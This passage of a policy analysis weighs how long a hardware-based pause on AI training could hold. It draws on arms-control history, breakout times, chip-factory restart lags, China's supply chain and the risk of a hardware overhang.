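These estimates rely on the history of arms control. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* describes three other agreements that the United States has left.

| Agreement | What it covered | Took effect | How it ended | Years |
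|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | 1972 | United States withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | 1988 | Collapsed in 2019 after mutual accusations | 31 |
| START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994 | Expired in 2009 | 15 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 2002 | United States withdrew in 2020 | 19 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 | 15 |
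| Iran nuclear deal | Uranium enrichment | 2016 | United States withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

Only the Iran deal ended within ten years, so 48% looks pessimistic. But the table leaves out agreements that never took effect, such as START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 1993. An AI deal would also forbid something far more profitable than missiles. The 48% is an informed guess for now, and the AI Futures Project's list of further work on *Plan A* includes more serious research on these base rates and on how an AI deal would differ from earlier ones.

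Better inspections would not necessarily have saved these agreements. An article in The Strategist, a site run by an Australian think tank, argues that arms control broke down because governments chose to withdraw, not because it had stopped working. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits of its nuclear deal before President Trump abandoned it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, worry more about cheating, and expect China to cheat as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under later agreements. Hardware limits offer some protection against both withdrawal and cheating, because a chip that cannot train models stays that way whatever its owner's government decides.

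An agreement can also weaken without ending. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep to the treaty's limits, according to PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*, but American inspectors could no longer check. If the same happened to a ban on training, other countries could not check how data centres were using training-capable chips. Losing inspections would matter less if the data centres held only hardwired chips, although somebody would still have to monitor the chip factories.

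### Breakout time

The Iran deal is a useful comparison because it combined rules with physical limits. Its negotiators aimed for a long breakout time, which is how long a party would need to pass the forbidden level once it started breaking the agreement. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The deal raised this to at least a year because Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad.

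Those limits continued to slow Iran after the deal began to fail. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, but Iran's breakout time did not fall back to a few months until about the start of 2021. Restarting was easier because Iran had stored the removed centrifuges instead of destroying them. Even with the extra time, diplomats failed to agree on a replacement deal, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

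A September 2026 proposal applies the same idea to AI. Governments would decide how capable a model to permit by estimating how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from that model to a dangerous one, meaning one able to do AI research without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal recommends a breakout time of two to three years, partly because any estimate could be badly wrong. Governments could still react if an expected three years turned out to be one, but they might not be able to if an expected one year turned out to be four months.

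Having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half, but a capable AI model can help develop its successor, so the last stage of AI development may be the fastest. By the proposal's estimate, AI was one to two years from fully automated research in September 2026. It suggests destroying the weights of the best models, including GPT-6, and would lower the permitted level if someone released a better training method.

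A hardwired pause would add its restart lag of six to nine months to this breakout time of one to two years, for a total of roughly 18 to 33 months, which is close to the proposal's target. But a country that left after several years would start with better methods, so its breakout time would be shorter. Lowering the permitted level would also require replacing any chips that have a model etched into them.

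### How fast factories could switch back

The INF Treaty shows why destroying hardware may not prevent a quick restart if similar production continues. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. In August 2019, just 16 days after it ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type the treaty had banned. The treaty had covered only land-based missiles, and American factories had kept making a similar missile, the Tomahawk, for ships. A working weapon took much longer than a test, as the army did not receive its new launchers until late 2022.

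Making inference chips would likewise keep the AI chip industry practised. A country would not need a new design if it had kept the design files for an old training chip and a factory still ran the right manufacturing process. Making an advanced wafer takes about three or four months because it involves more than a thousand steps. Packaging, testing and building the servers might take another one or two, and installing them in existing data centres another two or three. These times add up to the estimate of six to nine months. A new design would add at least a year at today's pace, though AI tools could shorten this.

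Making enough chips would add very little to the delay. At the 2026 rate of about 33 million H100-equivalents a year, factories could produce 325,000 in less than four days, enough for a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. A party planning to leave the pause could also prepare by storing half-finished wafers or ordering more memory than inference chips required, so inspectors would have to watch for both.

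Keeping inference production therefore weakens the pause. Governments could recover some of the lost delay by approving only hardwired chips like Taalas's and closing the production lines for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A country that left the pause would then have to rebuild those lines. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little under three. Memory and packaging lines could be quicker, particularly if the buildings were still standing, so two to four years is a reasonable guess. But the memory makers would lose some of their most profitable business, so they would fight this much harder than a switch to inference chips that still used their products.

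Only dismantling would make the lag much longer than that. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates a lag of more than a decade, and ASML's history supports this. The company shipped its first experimental extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chip makers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. A second attempt would probably go faster, because engineers would know that the machines work and could use surviving documents and parts. Krueger's April plan would try to prevent this by monitoring the engineers.

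These are rough restart lags for different starting points:

| What exists when the agreement ends | What the leaver has to do | Restart lag |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips that can train | Remove the inspectors, assemble data and staff | Days to weeks |
| Retrofitted chips | Break the seals and reconnect the servers | Weeks to a few months |
| Inference-only chips, with factories running and an old design available | Make, package and install training chips | Six to nine months |
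| The same, but with no usable design | Design a chip first | About two years |
| Hardwired chips, with memory and packaging lines closed | Rebuild those lines | Two to four years |
| No advanced chip factories or lithography machines | Rebuild the supply chain | Perhaps a decade or more |

The lag for inference-only chips assumes that they cannot train models. If the only thing stopping a programmable chip from training were a network limit that engineers could remove, a restart would take about as long as with retrofitted chips.

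### China's position

China's separate supply chain would restart more slowly than TSMC's. At the rate Huawei was shipping chips in late 2025, China would take about seven and a half months to make 325,000 H100-equivalents, while the other large designers together shipped that many in a week. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes Huawei's processors with older equipment and exposes each wafer more times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

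China is working on both this problem and its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next chips would use its own memory. A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in early 2025. It had not made a working chip by the end of that year, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. A ten-year pause would give China plenty of time to catch up, since extreme ultraviolet machines could still be used legally to make phone and inference chips.

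Dismantling the chip industry in only some countries would be risky. If governments closed TSMC and ASML but China kept its own factories, China could restart sooner than any other country, even with inferior chips. If every country kept its factories and made inference chips, the American side could produce far more than China once the pause broke down. But the United States would need help from Taiwan and probably South Korea, whose governments might refuse, while China could act alone.

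### The reward for leaving first

A longer restart lag does not necessarily reduce the lead of a country that leaves the pause. Suppose two countries each need nine months to restart. One begins in secret, and the other notices two months later and starts too. The first is two months ahead, the same lead it would have if both could start training overnight.

The second country would find out seven months before its rival could begin a training run, which would give it time to negotiate, impose sanctions or persuade suppliers to stop cooperating. If the chips could already train, the second country would find out when a 90-day run was two-thirds finished.

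Unequal lags could make leaving more tempting. If one country needed six months to restart and the other needed 18, the faster one would gain a year's lead even if it announced its plans on the first day. The slower one might then attack the faster one's factories before they produced any chips. Friedman similarly thinks Plan A's deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite sabotage, seizure or a pre-emptive strike. TSMC's plants in Taiwan would be an obvious target. To keep the lags similar, the agreement would have to limit each side's factories as well as its chips.

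### Time for a new deal

Six to nine months is very little time for arms-control negotiations. START took nine years to negotiate, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. American and Russian negotiators began serious work on its replacement, New START, in 2009, and their presidents signed it in April 2010, four months after START expired. That was much faster, but the negotiators had an old treaty to work from, and relations between the two countries were unusually good.

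Relations might be much worse after an AI agreement collapsed. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need some mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Fear of a restarted AI race might make both sides feel that vulnerable, but the other side would have trouble trusting a country that had just broken its promise.

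Nuclear diplomacy in 2026 is not encouraging either. New START expired on 5 February without a successor, and the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* says the number of deployed warheads could increase for the first time in more than 35 years. According to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), the Trump administration considers agreements with Russia alone "obsolete" because China is building up its arsenal, and wants a deal that includes all three countries.

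A lag of two to four years would be far more useful because it could outlast the government that broke the agreement. It would also give two willing governments enough time to finish a treaty, as New START shows.

### A restart after ten years

Better training methods could undermine the lag. Suppose a country that leaves the agreement wants to carry out a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, in 90 days. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would contribute about 3.1×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 325,000 of them.

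Suppose methods improve 1.5-fold a year, half the threefold rate before the pause, because researchers have lost most of the chips they used for experiments. After ten years, the same result would take 1/58 as much computing, or about 5,600 H100s. The party leaving the pause might already have that many. If inspectors had missed 20,000 chips when the pause began, as Krueger's estimate implies, and 9% of those still working failed each year, about 7,800 would still work after ten years.

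| Yearly improvement in methods | H100s needed after ten years | When 20,000 hidden chips would become enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 125,000 | Not within the ten years |
| 1.5-fold | 5,600 | After about nine years |
| 3-fold | 6 | After about three years |

The result is worse if inspectors miss more chips. If 300,000 were hidden, 117,000 would survive, and an improvement of only 11% a year would then be enough. The calculation assumes that one country holds all the hidden chips and can link them together, so it probably overstates the danger from chips scattered among many owners.

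In these cases the leaver would not have to wait for a factory, and might not even have to leave the agreement openly. But the run would only match a model from around the start of the pause. The equivalent of a run 100 times larger would still take about 560,000 H100s after ten years of 1.5-fold improvement. Most leavers would need new chips for that, so the restart lag would protect everyone else.

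### Hardware overhang

Critics in 2023 feared a sudden jump, which would come from a hardware overhang, computing power that builds up unused while developers can't train models. Plan A has a version of this problem.

Forethought calculates the possible effect using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If Plan A broke down in 2033, with 100 times as much computing as at the start, the explosion would be 25 times as fast. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that might have taken a year would take less than a day. The list of further work on *Plan A* gives a similar estimate that a tenfold cut in computing would slow the explosion about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

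Forethought doubts that governments would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy the new data centres after a collapse, because this would wreck much of their own economy as well as their rival's. They would have to destroy the chip factories too, or the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, adds that governments may refuse to sign an agreement whose collapse would be so expensive.

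Under a hardwired pause, nobody would have to bomb a stockpile in a crisis, and inference services could keep running after a collapse. Under Plan A, each country would keep an agreed reserve of hardware in case the deal broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly suggests that this reserve could include huge numbers of chips with the weights of safer models built in.

But some of the overhang would move from data centres to factories. At their 2026 output, chip makers could rebuild the old stock of training chips in 18 months, the same time it would have taken to replace it. If sales of inference chips had encouraged them to expand output fivefold, they would need less than four months. The power supplies and buildings would already exist.

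Better training methods would create an overhang of their own. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year for ten years, the first run on 325,000 new H100s would match a run of about 6×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP using the original methods. That 58-fold gain from better methods is as much as training runs used to grow in two and a half years. The gain could be larger if AI systems on legal chips had been used during the pause to look for better methods, and no limit on chip production would prevent it.

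*Five counterintuitive insights* warns that a badly designed slowdown can leave the world worse off if computing power builds up in the meantime. One co-author guesses that a well-run ten-year Plan A would give a 95% chance of a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown with strict computing limits and no exceptions for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. The 50% case is the closest to a hardwired pause, though it limits computing without removing the ability to train.

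Forethought would rather ban new computing hardware and factory construction at first and let AI improve slowly through better methods, mainly because governments could allow more hardware later but would struggle to get rid of hardware that already existed. A hardwired pause could include the same ban on new factories. Existing plants would still replace old chips and supply a large inference market, but chip makers would lose most of their growth, which is one of the main benefits that keeping inference was supposed to offer them.
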